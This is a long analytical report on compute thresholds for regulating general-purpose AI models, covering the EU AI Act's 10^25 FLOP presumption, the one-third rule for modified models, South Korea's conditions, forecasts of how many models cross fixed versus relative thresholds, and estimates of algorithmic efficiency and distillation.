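Generating private synthetic data can push a provider's total compute over the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If a model with 100 billion parameters generates 15 trillion tokens, at about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, that adds 2 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A provider that uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for the training itself would then exceed the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^25, even if it trained on only a tenth of the generated text.

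The exclusion for parent models has the opposite effect. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can transfer much of the larger model's ability with little compute. A developer could distill a model that took 10^26 FLOP into one with a counted total of 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The efficient model in the example above could be made this way. It is less clear that a company could get this lower count by distilling its own models, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to develop a model after its large pretraining run as part of the same model's life. The Commission also names distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, interprets the guidelines as keeping smaller variants of a general-purpose model in the general-purpose category.

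Providers can use any method of estimating compute, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. If a provider estimates 5 × 10^24, the actual compute could be anywhere from 3.5 × 10^24 to 6.5 × 10^24, which is still below the 10^25 threshold. But an estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could be accurate to within 30% and still put the model on the wrong side of the threshold.

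A provider should make its first estimate before the large pretraining run begins, since it has to allocate the chips in advance. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the two weeks for giving notice start then. If it doesn't, the provider has to keep monitoring its actual and expected compute throughout the model's life, including after release. Our efficient developer could owe a notice later if a long period of reinforcement learning more than doubled its total.

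Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically be certain of crossing the threshold one to three weeks before its final pretraining run. Because a notice at that stage contains little information about risk, they recommend further notices when training ends and when the model is final.

### The one-third rule for modified models

Companies often further train another developer's model. Under the Commission's rough criterion, such a company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. This threshold is relative to the model the company started from, so it doesn't change when someone else trains a larger one.

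The European Commission's reasoning follows from the formula of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one. A fixed compute threshold would therefore cover modest changes to large models and exclude drastic changes to small ones. Setting the threshold as a fraction of the original model's training compute avoids this problem because the threshold rises with the compute used to train the original.

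If the original model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the threshold for a modification is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure instead uses a third of the relevant fixed threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't. In this example, not knowing the original model's training compute lowers the threshold by a factor of six, so companies that modify models have a good reason to ask for that figure.

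The one-third fraction also leads to an odd result for very large models. If the original model took 10^26 FLOP to train, a company could use 3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without meeting the criterion, although a new model trained from scratch with that much compute would be at three times the presumption threshold. The Commission has some protection against this because the fraction is only an indication, and the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

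When a company becomes the provider of a modified model with systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new model has high-impact capabilities too. The company must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties. For ordinary general-purpose models, the company's duties cover only the modification. The Commission expected few modifications to meet the criterion in 2025 and described it as mainly forward-looking.

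### The Joint Research Centre's advice

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, assembled 15 outside experts to advise on how to classify models. They worked from September 2024 to June 2025 and produced six studies, which give their authors' views rather than the Commission's.

In their paper on compute, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably don't pose systemic risks. They wanted the threshold to cover roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which a regulator with limited staff could examine properly. The threshold would have to rise regularly because the largest training runs keep growing. If it were reviewed every six months, it would need to allow for the compute used in those runs to double between reviews.

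They suggested two ways to keep the threshold up to date, which a regulator could combine. One is a formula, such as setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. The other is a twice-yearly review of how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and how efficient algorithms have become.

The main argument for a higher threshold is that the Commission can designate models that fall below it, so, as Erben and colleagues point out, the threshold doesn't need to be perfect. If it were 10^26 FLOP, the trailing model in the examples above, at 3 × 10^25, would no longer need a rebuttal to be excluded. But the developer of the model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and level with the best would no longer have to notify the Commission, which would have to find that model itself, along with the small efficient one. Raising the threshold saves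 effort on assessing unremarkable models but increases reliance on designation, which is slower.

The study also describes two ways a rising threshold could fail. First, developers might keep improving old pretrained models with later training that uses little compute, so that capabilities advanced while total compute barely changed. Erben and colleagues say this would invalidate compute-based rules altogether, though they saw no sign of it. Second, algorithms might improve faster than compute grows, which would force the threshold down. The rule would then need another condition, such as a development date, to exclude old models.

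Other studies in the collection consider measures other than compute. Hobbhahn and colleagues' weighted benchmark score, described earlier, is one attempt to make "match or exceed" measurable. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* proposes combining capability triggers with tests for particular harms, such as cyberattack. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* suggests how to measure reach, since some problems, including a model's biases, become systemic when very many people use the model.

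### The position in late 2026

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, although providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties only since August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), so the experts' concern about capacity seems reasonable.

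The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties.

The EU amended several parts of the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI but left the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's consolidated text of July 27, 2026 marks every passage that the omnibus changed, and none are in Article 51, which contains the threshold. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reported that the omnibus postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also added bans on systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without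 consent. High-risk systems are a separate category, which depends mostly on what people use a system for.

So far, the fixed threshold has probably determined nearly all classifications, and there is little public record of exceptions. Since August 2025, the Commission has been able to designate models below the threshold and decide whether providers have rebutted the presumption for models above it. It doesn't seem to have designated any model below the threshold by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether any provider has rebutted the presumption. The scientific panel, whose alerts can lead to a designation, met in person for the first time on November 23, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

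### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act and the decree that implements it took effect on January 22, 2026. Some summaries, such as Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026), describe the decree's test for "high-performance AI" as a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP. But compute is only one of three conditions. Eichen, in *A window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, explains that a system must meet all of them:

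- Its training took at least 10^26 FLOP in total.
- It represents state-of-the-art technology.
- It could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights.

DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* gives the same combination. (Eichen's article has 10^26 operations "per second", which must be a slip, since the test concerns cumulative compute.)

Like the EU, South Korea combines a fixed compute threshold with a comparison to the best technology, but it uses the threshold differently. In the EU, a model that crosses the threshold is presumed to belong to the regulated class, and a model below it can still be included. In South Korea, the threshold is a minimum, and the other two conditions can only exclude models that meet it. Both models in the European examples are below 10^26 FLOP, so neither would qualify, even if the small one were the best in the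 world. A trailing model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP should also be exempt, without the European procedure for rebutting a presumption, although somebody still has to decide what "state of the art" means.

South Korea also has a one-third rule, but it is based on parameters instead of compute. A company that retrains at least a third of a model's parameters may become responsible for it. Developers of covered systems must run a risk management program and report serious safety incidents within 24 hours. The penalties are much lighter than the EU's. Fines go up to 30 million won (around $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

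## 2024 to 2026: how many models each threshold captures

As training runs get bigger, a threshold fixed at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP covers more new models every year, while a threshold at one tenth of the largest run should cover a fairly steady number. Two forecasts from spring 2025, one by Kumar and Manning and the other in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), estimate these numbers. In both, the number of models above the fixed thresholds grows quickly, but the forecasts differ on how many models are close to the largest run at any time, which is the number that matters most for a relative threshold.

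### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning used data on 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database, mainly to see how developers spread their computing power between large and small models. Their forecast, which runs to 2028, has four steps:

1. Project the total compute available for AI. The median growth rate is about 4.1 times a year, or roughly 280-fold over four years.
2. Divide it between training and other uses, such as running finished models for customers.
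3. Assume what share of the training compute goes to the largest run, which sets the frontier for that year.
4. Spread the rest over smaller models in the pattern of past years, and count the models above each line.

They also ran the method on past years as a check. The results are ranges because most inputs are uncertain. They forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. The number of new models above each fixed threshold grows every year. For a relative threshold one order of magnitude below the largest training run, the median forecast is 14 to 16 models a year, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35.

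These figures aren't directly comparable, because the fixed-threshold figures are running totals and the relative ones are annual. At 15 models a year, the relative rule would cover about 60 models from 2025 to 2028 if none left the category, which is well within the range for the 10^26 threshold. So over four years, the relative rule doesn't clearly save a regulator any work compared with that threshold. It saves work later, because the number of models added each year keeps growing under the fixed threshold but not under the relative rule, or earlier if old models can leave the category.

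If the threshold resets every three months, as in the paper's example, 14 to 16 models a year means about four new models per period. Keeping the threshold fixed for that long loosens it slightly. If the compute used in the largest runs grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, it grows by a factor of about 1.5 in three months, so by the end of the period a model could qualify with about one fifteenth of the newest leader's compute instead of one tenth. If the threshold stayed fixed for a year, a model could qualify with about one forty-fifth by the end.

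The assumed share of the largest run has a large effect on the relative count. Suppose the largest run takes half of a year's training compute. All the other runs together then use only as much as the largest one, and each needs at least a tenth of that to qualify, so at most ten of them can. If the largest run takes a fifth, which is about its share in Epoch AI's median scenario, the others have four times its compute between them and the limit rises to 40. With s for the largest run's share:

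other models within one order of magnitude ≤ 10 × (1 − s) / s

For Kumar and Manning's other margins, 0.5 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, the 10 in the formula becomes about 3.2 and 31.6. At a share of one fifth, the limits are then 12 and 126 models. Actual counts would be lower, since some of the compute goes to models far above the line and some to models below it. The limits still indicate how sensitive the category is to the margin, since widening it from 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude multiplies the maximum by ten.

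### Why the relative count stays steady

Under the one-tenth rule, a model qualifies if its training compute is at least 0.1 of the largest run's. If every run becomes ten times larger, these fractions don't change, so the same number of models qualify. Under a fixed threshold T, a model qualifies if its fraction is at least T/L, where L is the compute of the largest run. As L grows, T/L falls, so models that are smaller relative to the largest run qualify.

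Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010, and it recommends summarizing the recent trend in frontier models as growth of 4 to 5 times a year. For frontier language models since 2020, it estimates growth of about 5 times a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. At 4 to 5 times a year, L grows tenfold every 17 to 20 months.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that in a typical year developers release 10 models within one order of magnitude of the largest run, 20 in the next order of magnitude down, and 30 in the one after that. A relative threshold set at a tenth of the largest run covers 10 new models every year. A fixed threshold that starts at the same level also covers 10 a year at first, but it covers 30 a year after about a year and a half, when all the runs are ten times bigger, and 60 a year after another year and a half.

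The same reasoning applies to any margin, but only if the distribution of models below the largest keeps its shape. Epoch AI found no clear trend in this distribution from 2010 to 2024, which is decent support for the assumption over long periods. Individual years vary a lot, though, and using the pattern from 2010 instead of 2017 can change the predicted counts by up to a factor of two.

One way to break the pattern is for a single developer to pull far ahead. This happened in February 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about nine times that of the largest earlier run with a numerical estimate, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5.0 × 10^25. The one-tenth line would have jumped from 5.0 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^25. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out a week later with an estimated 3.4 × 10^25, was nearly seven times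 above the old line but below the new one. (Under a three-month freeze it would still have qualified, because the regulator would have set the line in January.)

A relative rule can also capture too many models. If the leader stops scaling up and others catch up, or if many more companies can afford very large training runs, more models meet the threshold even though it hasn't moved. A regulator that chose the one-tenth margin to capture about 15 models a year could end up with several times as many.

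### Epoch AI's counts

Grok-3 was also the first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP. Models had accumulated much faster above the lower European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models above that threshold, the oldest being GPT-4 from March 2023, and another 22 that it considers probably below but can't rule out. The 33 models come from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of them. A regulator's workload depends on the number of developers as well as the number of models, since reviewing a fifth model from a familiar company presumably takes less effort than reviewing the first from a new one.

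The list gives numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 models. The table shows how many of those 25 each threshold would capture with Grok-3 as the reference model.

| Threshold | Line (FLOP) | Models at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, EU | 10^25 | 25 |
| Fixed, US | 10^26 | 2 |
| 0.5 orders of magnitude below Grok-3 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2 |
| 1 order of magnitude below | 4.6 × 10^25 | 6 |
| 1.5 orders of magnitude below | 1.5 × 10^25 | 19 |

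A real rule would compare each model with the largest training run at the time of its release, and on that basis the one-tenth rule captures many more models. In 2024, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the reference, at least a dozen new models on the list exceeded the threshold. After Grok-3 raised the threshold, four more models exceeded it in the next few months: GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training. Two of the four exceeded it only slightly. Still, both periods are roughly consistent with Kumar and Manning's 14 to 16 models a year, and the list has no numerical estimates for several other likely candidates, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

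The older threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which the EU now uses as a rough test for general-purpose models, once marked unusually large models but now covers hundreds. Epoch AI listed 81 models above it in 2024 and at least 324 by May 2025. *CPSC 573 Data Cleaning Report*, a student project that describes a 2026 copy of Epoch AI's files, gives about 491 entries for large-scale models. Better searching accounts for some of the increase.

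### Epoch AI's projections

Epoch AI's forecast resembles Kumar and Manning's, but it starts from spending on the largest training cluster and also extrapolates the number of notable models released each year. It has a median scenario, which continues past trends, and two others meant as plausible extremes.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
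| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

I would put little weight on the aggressive column.

Training all the models in Epoch AI's scenario would take around 700 gigawatts of power in 2030, while most projections put total demand from AI data centers closer to 100 gigawatts. Epoch AI calls the scenario plausible but unlikely.

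In the median scenario, about 80 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2028 and 235 by 2030. That implies about 140 at the end of 2028, near the top of Kumar and Manning's range of 45 to 148. By 2030, 10^26 FLOP would be an average amount of compute for a notable model. Raising the fixed threshold to 10^27 FLOP would delay this growth by only about a year at first, and more than 100 models would exceed that threshold too by 2030.

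The two forecasts differ more on the relative count. Epoch AI uses the same one-tenth margin, but its historical median is only 3 models a year, and its median scenario reaches 11 in 2030. Much of the gap arises because Epoch AI's figure goes back to 2010, when few organizations trained very large models. The count then rose rapidly from 2019 to 2024, and the releases of 2024 and early 2025 fit Kumar and Manning's forecast better. However, the range for 2030 is 3 to 56 models, so "steady" describes the median forecast and not any particular year.

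### The count in late 2026

There doesn't seem to be a complete public count of the models each threshold captured as of late 2026, and it is unclear how large the largest runs were by then. In September 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was still xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest runs had grown 4 to 5 times a year after Grok-3, they would have reached about 4 × 10^27 to 6 × 10^27 FLOP by that month. A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest known run would therefore have stayed at roughly 5 × 10^25 FLOP for a year and a half.

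Part of the explanation is probably that developers delayed large pretraining runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies using a lot of compute on experiments to find better training methods before committing to long, expensive pretraining runs. They certainly had more compute available. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that OpenAI's compute spending was growing 3x per year, compared with 4x for Anthropic. Some of this compute went to serving customers, but some could have gone to large, unannounced training runs.

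The world's supply of AI chips may also be growing more slowly than Kumar and Manning assumed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives a 2.6-fold increase in computing capacity over a year, while Kumar and Manning's median for total compute is 4.1-fold. The two measures may not match exactly, but over four years the slower rate gives a 46-fold increase instead of a 280-fold one. If the slower rate continued, the forecasts for fixed thresholds would be too high, but the count under a relative threshold would hardly change.

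Even so, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the 10^25 threshold in the following months. It is much less clear how many models exceed 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, thought that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could be above 10^26 but that some of its Opus models were probably below it.

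This makes Epoch AI's projection of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 look somewhat high, though outsiders can't check it. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* relied on that projection in August 2026 to argue that a threshold meant for a handful of systems would soon cover a couple of hundred. It seems right that more models will cross any fixed threshold while training runs keep growing, but the dates depend on a growth rate that the known runs haven't followed since early 2025.

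### Defining the frontier as the ten largest models

A relative definition can also use rank instead of distance. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten most compute-intensive models when it came out. They used this definition to measure how fast training costs were growing (about 2.4 times a year since 2016), not to propose a legal rule, but a relative legal rule would also have to determine which models belong to the frontier at each date.

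The top-ten rule selected 41 of the 276 models that were published between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and had compute estimates, or about five a year. The 276 exclude fine-tuned versions of other models on the list. The group always has ten members, but the number of new entrants depends on how often developers train a model larger than the current tenth-largest. There could be dozens in a year of rapid scaling and none in a stagnant year.

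Cottier and colleagues compared this rule with three alternatives, including methods that select a top percentage of models or those far enough above the historical compute trend. Most gave similar cost trends, but selecting by distance from the compute trend left out many earlier models and made costs appear to grow more slowly. They preferred the top ten because the other methods depend on data about models outside the frontier. Adding a batch of small models to the database changes the percentiles and the trend line but not which ten models are largest. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use the growth trend as its reference, which has the same problem unless the regulator fits the trend only to the largest runs.

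The choice of ten is fairly arbitrary. Cottier and colleagues wanted enough models for their statistics while staying close to the frontier, and they got similar growth rates with the top 3, 5 and 20. That robustness is less reassuring for a regulator, because the number decides which companies have legal duties. Epoch AI's database page defined frontier models as the top 5 in January 2025, but its *Data on AI Models* (2025) now uses the top 10.

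When one developer pulls ahead, a threshold set at the compute of the tenth-largest model moves less than one set at a tenth of the largest model's compute. Among the models with numerical estimates on Epoch AI's list, the tenth-largest before Grok-3 had used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. After Grok-3, the new tenth-largest had used about the same amount, so the top-ten threshold stayed at 2.1 × 10^25 while the one-tenth threshold rose ninefold. The top-ten threshold also falls less when a large run is kept secret. Without Grok-3, the one-tenth threshold in mid-2025 would have been 1.5 × 10^25 instead of 4.6 × 10^25, and the top-ten threshold would have been 3.4 × 10^25 instead of 3.6 × 10^25.

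The drawback of a top-ten rule appears when many developers are near the top. If 30 companies train models of nearly equal size, a one-tenth margin covers them all, but a top-ten rule covers only ten, selected by differences smaller than the error in the estimates.

### Missing models, estimated compute and undisclosed runs

All these counts rely on Epoch AI's data, which covers publicly known models. Epoch AI classes a model as notable if it also meets a criterion such as state-of-the-art results, many citations or wide use. Coverage is good near the frontier, where models tend to be well known, but poor at lower levels of compute. Of the at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, 156 were notable, and only 84 of those had specific compute estimates. Epoch AI warns that its projections could be too low by a factor of four or more for thresholds two or three orders of magnitude below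 the largest run, a range that a fixed threshold eventually falls into as the largest runs grow.

The counts also depend on how "model" is defined. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 as one model, because the developer made R1 by training V3 further. A law that counted every substantially modified version separately would cover more models. The projections also don't account for the effects of regulation, such as a developer staying just below a fixed threshold to avoid the duties that come with crossing it.

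Most of the estimates are rough. Epoch AI considers its "confident" records accurate to within a factor of 3, its "likely" ones to within 10 and its "speculative" ones to within 30. The true value behind a speculative estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore be anywhere from 1.7 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^27, a range that includes both fixed thresholds. The errors matter less for a total than for a single model because some cancel out, but a regulator could not impose duties on a company based on estimates this rough.

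When a developer reveals too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from benchmark scores. In Epoch AI's tests on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. The method also assumes a typical relationship between compute and performance, so it tends to overestimate the compute of unusually efficient models, which are the ones on which compute and performance rules disagree most.

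Developers could settle many of these questions by publishing their figures, but they usually keep them secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) notes. Outsiders may therefore overestimate the compute used to train known models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that public estimates for Anthropic's models have typically been too high. Outsiders may also miss whole training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that a developer with 1 million could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at once. Each of those runs would exceed 10^25 FLOP, but a public count would miss them if the resulting models stayed inside the company.

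## 2024 to 2026: when compute and performance come apart

Models trained with the same amount of compute often differ in performance, so a compute rule and a performance rule can cover different training runs. Besides using more training compute, developers improve models by using better algorithms and data, training on a larger model's outputs, applying reinforcement learning, and letting the finished model compute for longer before it answers. Some of these methods add nothing to a model's training compute, and others can add much less than the improvement in performance would suggest.

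### Better algorithms and data

Researchers measure gains in algorithmic efficiency by how much less training compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance. If a score that once took 10^25 FLOP now takes 2 × 10^24, efficiency has risen fivefold. The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, since much of the gain may come from cleaner or better-chosen data. Compute thresholds don't account for such gains, because they are based only on the number of operations and not on how well a developer uses them.

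*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved roughly every eight months. Its statistical model treats better algorithms as equivalent to a larger model and more training data, and combines the two effects. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the sample was 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, and the halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 each year. The estimate covers only pretraining.

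A more recent estimate is about sixfold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and related each model's score to its training compute:

score = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a developer gains by scaling up the same recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. The estimate of k, which averages 0.168, comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share a recipe. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could instead use a year's gain to reach the same performance with less compute, by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

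The sixfold estimate depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models. The second Llama generation alone would give a gain of 4 times a year, the Llama 3.1 models would give 20, and the full range is from 1 to 50.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, got a much higher number using a slightly different measure, how quickly others catch up with a known capability. For each of several scores on a benchmark index, Scher found the models that had reached it with record-low compute and fitted a line through them. The median efficiency gain was 16 times a year, and a weighted average was about 60. Scher also included models that learned from stronger ones, which Ho and colleagues left out.

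The individual lines vary widely, from about 2-fold a year at one score to 30,000-fold at another. A commenter thought this showed the method was unreliable, but still predicted that the compute needed for one score would fall about 13-fold in the following year. Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

In the 2026 Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho reviewed these and other estimates and gave a best guess of tenfold growth a year for all training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. Ho also conceded a problem with the 2024 paper, which assumed that all developers are equally efficient at any given date. Correcting for that might make the growth rate up to nine times slower.

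### Gains that depend on scale

The formula above also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give reasons to doubt this. They removed well-known improvements from a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, first one at a time and then together. Together, the improvements they tested cut the compute needed by less than tenfold at that scale, while the 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023.

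They found a likely explanation by comparing transformers with LSTMs, the earlier design. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. They could account for a 3,360-fold total gain by extrapolating to the larger runs of 2023, with most of it coming from the switch to transformers. At around 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same decade might be only 20-fold.

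If this is right, developers with a lot of compute have gained far more from new algorithms than those with little, and the compute needed for a modest capability has fallen more slowly than the headline rates imply. But the experiments were tiny, and Ho points out that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reading, that researchers found algorithms suited to large runs because they were scaling up. In that case, they might find different ones if compute stopped growing.

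How often people compare algorithms also affects their estimates of algorithmic progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a 4-fold gain at 10^25. Anyone who compares today's algorithms with those of ten years ago will credit algorithms with a lot of progress that came from larger runs. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare algorithms every few months, which would keep this error small in their internal figures.

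The lowest recent estimate comes from models trained specifically for the study. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, in training runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better designs a 3.7-fold gain. The combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold gain from multiplying the two figures. Patel and Han expected their method to miss gains that appear only in large runs, and thought careful data filtering might matter less for large models.

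### A rising line and a falling line

Suppose the largest training run uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and this figure grows by a factor of 4.5 each year. After two years, the largest run uses 4.5 × 4.5 ≈ 20 times as much compute, or about 10^27 FLOP. A relative threshold set at one tenth of the largest run therefore rises from 5 × 10^24 to about 10^26 FLOP.

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that once took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to reach takes 36 times less compute after two years, or about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is just above 10^23 FLOP, the EU's rough threshold for counting a model as general-purpose. A threshold that marks novelty has meanwhile risen 20-fold, so it is now more than 700 times higher than one that marks a constant capability.

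The second line is much less certain than the first. The table shows where it would be under each estimate. All of them start from 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Compute needed two years later (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small training experiments | 1.57× | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical model, pretraining only | 2.7× | 6.9 × 10^23 |
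| Ho and colleagues | Capability scale, no distilled models | 6× | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Ho's 2026 essay | Judgment based on the literature | 10× | 5 × 10^22 |
| Scher, median | Record-low compute for each score | 16× | 2.0 × 10^22 |
| Scher, weighted average | Record-low compute for each score | 60× | 1.4 × 10^21 |

Every estimate shows the compute needed for a given level of performance falling, so the choice of estimate affects only how fast the compute and performance definitions diverge. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that catastrophically dangerous models might eventually need so little compute that developers could train them on small, unmonitored clusters.

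If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer that uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP in year 2 gets a model about as good as one that would have taken 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. The model beats the original leader, but its training compute is only about one-fiftieth of the relative compute threshold and one-fifth of the EU's fixed threshold. If the rule is meant to give the government early notice of new abilities, missing this model hardly matters, because the new leader has about 500 times as much compute. But if the original leader had an ability that justified safeguards, a developer can now reproduce that ability without triggering the rule.

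The example assumes that the largest runs keep growing, but the largest known runs haven't grown since early 2025. If they stayed at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the relative threshold would stay at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, because it depends on the size of the largest runs and not on their efficiency. Efficiency would keep improving, so matching the original leader in year 2 would take only 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

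### Why large developers still tend to be first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of greater efficiency. More developers can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer gets more performance from the compute it already has (the performance effect). Because large developers also benefit from the performance effect, they can reach new capabilities first even while older ones spread.

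Suppose one developer can use 10^27 FLOP for a training run and another can use 10^25. If efficiency improves sixfold a year for both, the smaller developer needs about two and a half years to match the larger one's original model, even if it never gets more compute. By then, the larger developer's efficiency has improved by the same factor, so it is still ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore want large developers to evaluate new models and share information about them, and governments to prepare defenses before the capabilities spread.

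Fairly good evidence supports this pattern up to early 2025. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed 809 language models and attributed 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. Efficiency mattered much more away from the frontier. The compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

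In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the highest scores that models reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, then checked whether later models stayed within those limits. The limits held up well on four of six benchmarks, with errors below 2%, but later models kept exceeding them in mathematical reasoning.

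Mathematics is one of the areas that reinforcement learning improved most, and Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025, when reasoning models were still new, so their result is weaker evidence about the frontier of late 2026. IT之家's report that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP weakens it further.

### Distillation from a larger model

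Old capabilities spread partly through distillation. An early example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its parent model's performance and took 3% as much compute to train. There doesn't seem to be an equally clean measurement for recent frontier models, because developers rarely say which models they distilled or how.

Most counts of training compute, including the EU's, leave out the compute used to train a distilled model's parent, and a relative compute threshold doesn't fix this. At the DistilBERT ratio, a model distilled from the world's largest would have 3% of the leader's compute, so it would fall below a threshold of one-tenth from the day it was finished, whether the parent took 10^25 FLOP or 10^28. A fixed threshold would at least cover the model distilled from the 10^28 FLOP parent, which would count as 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

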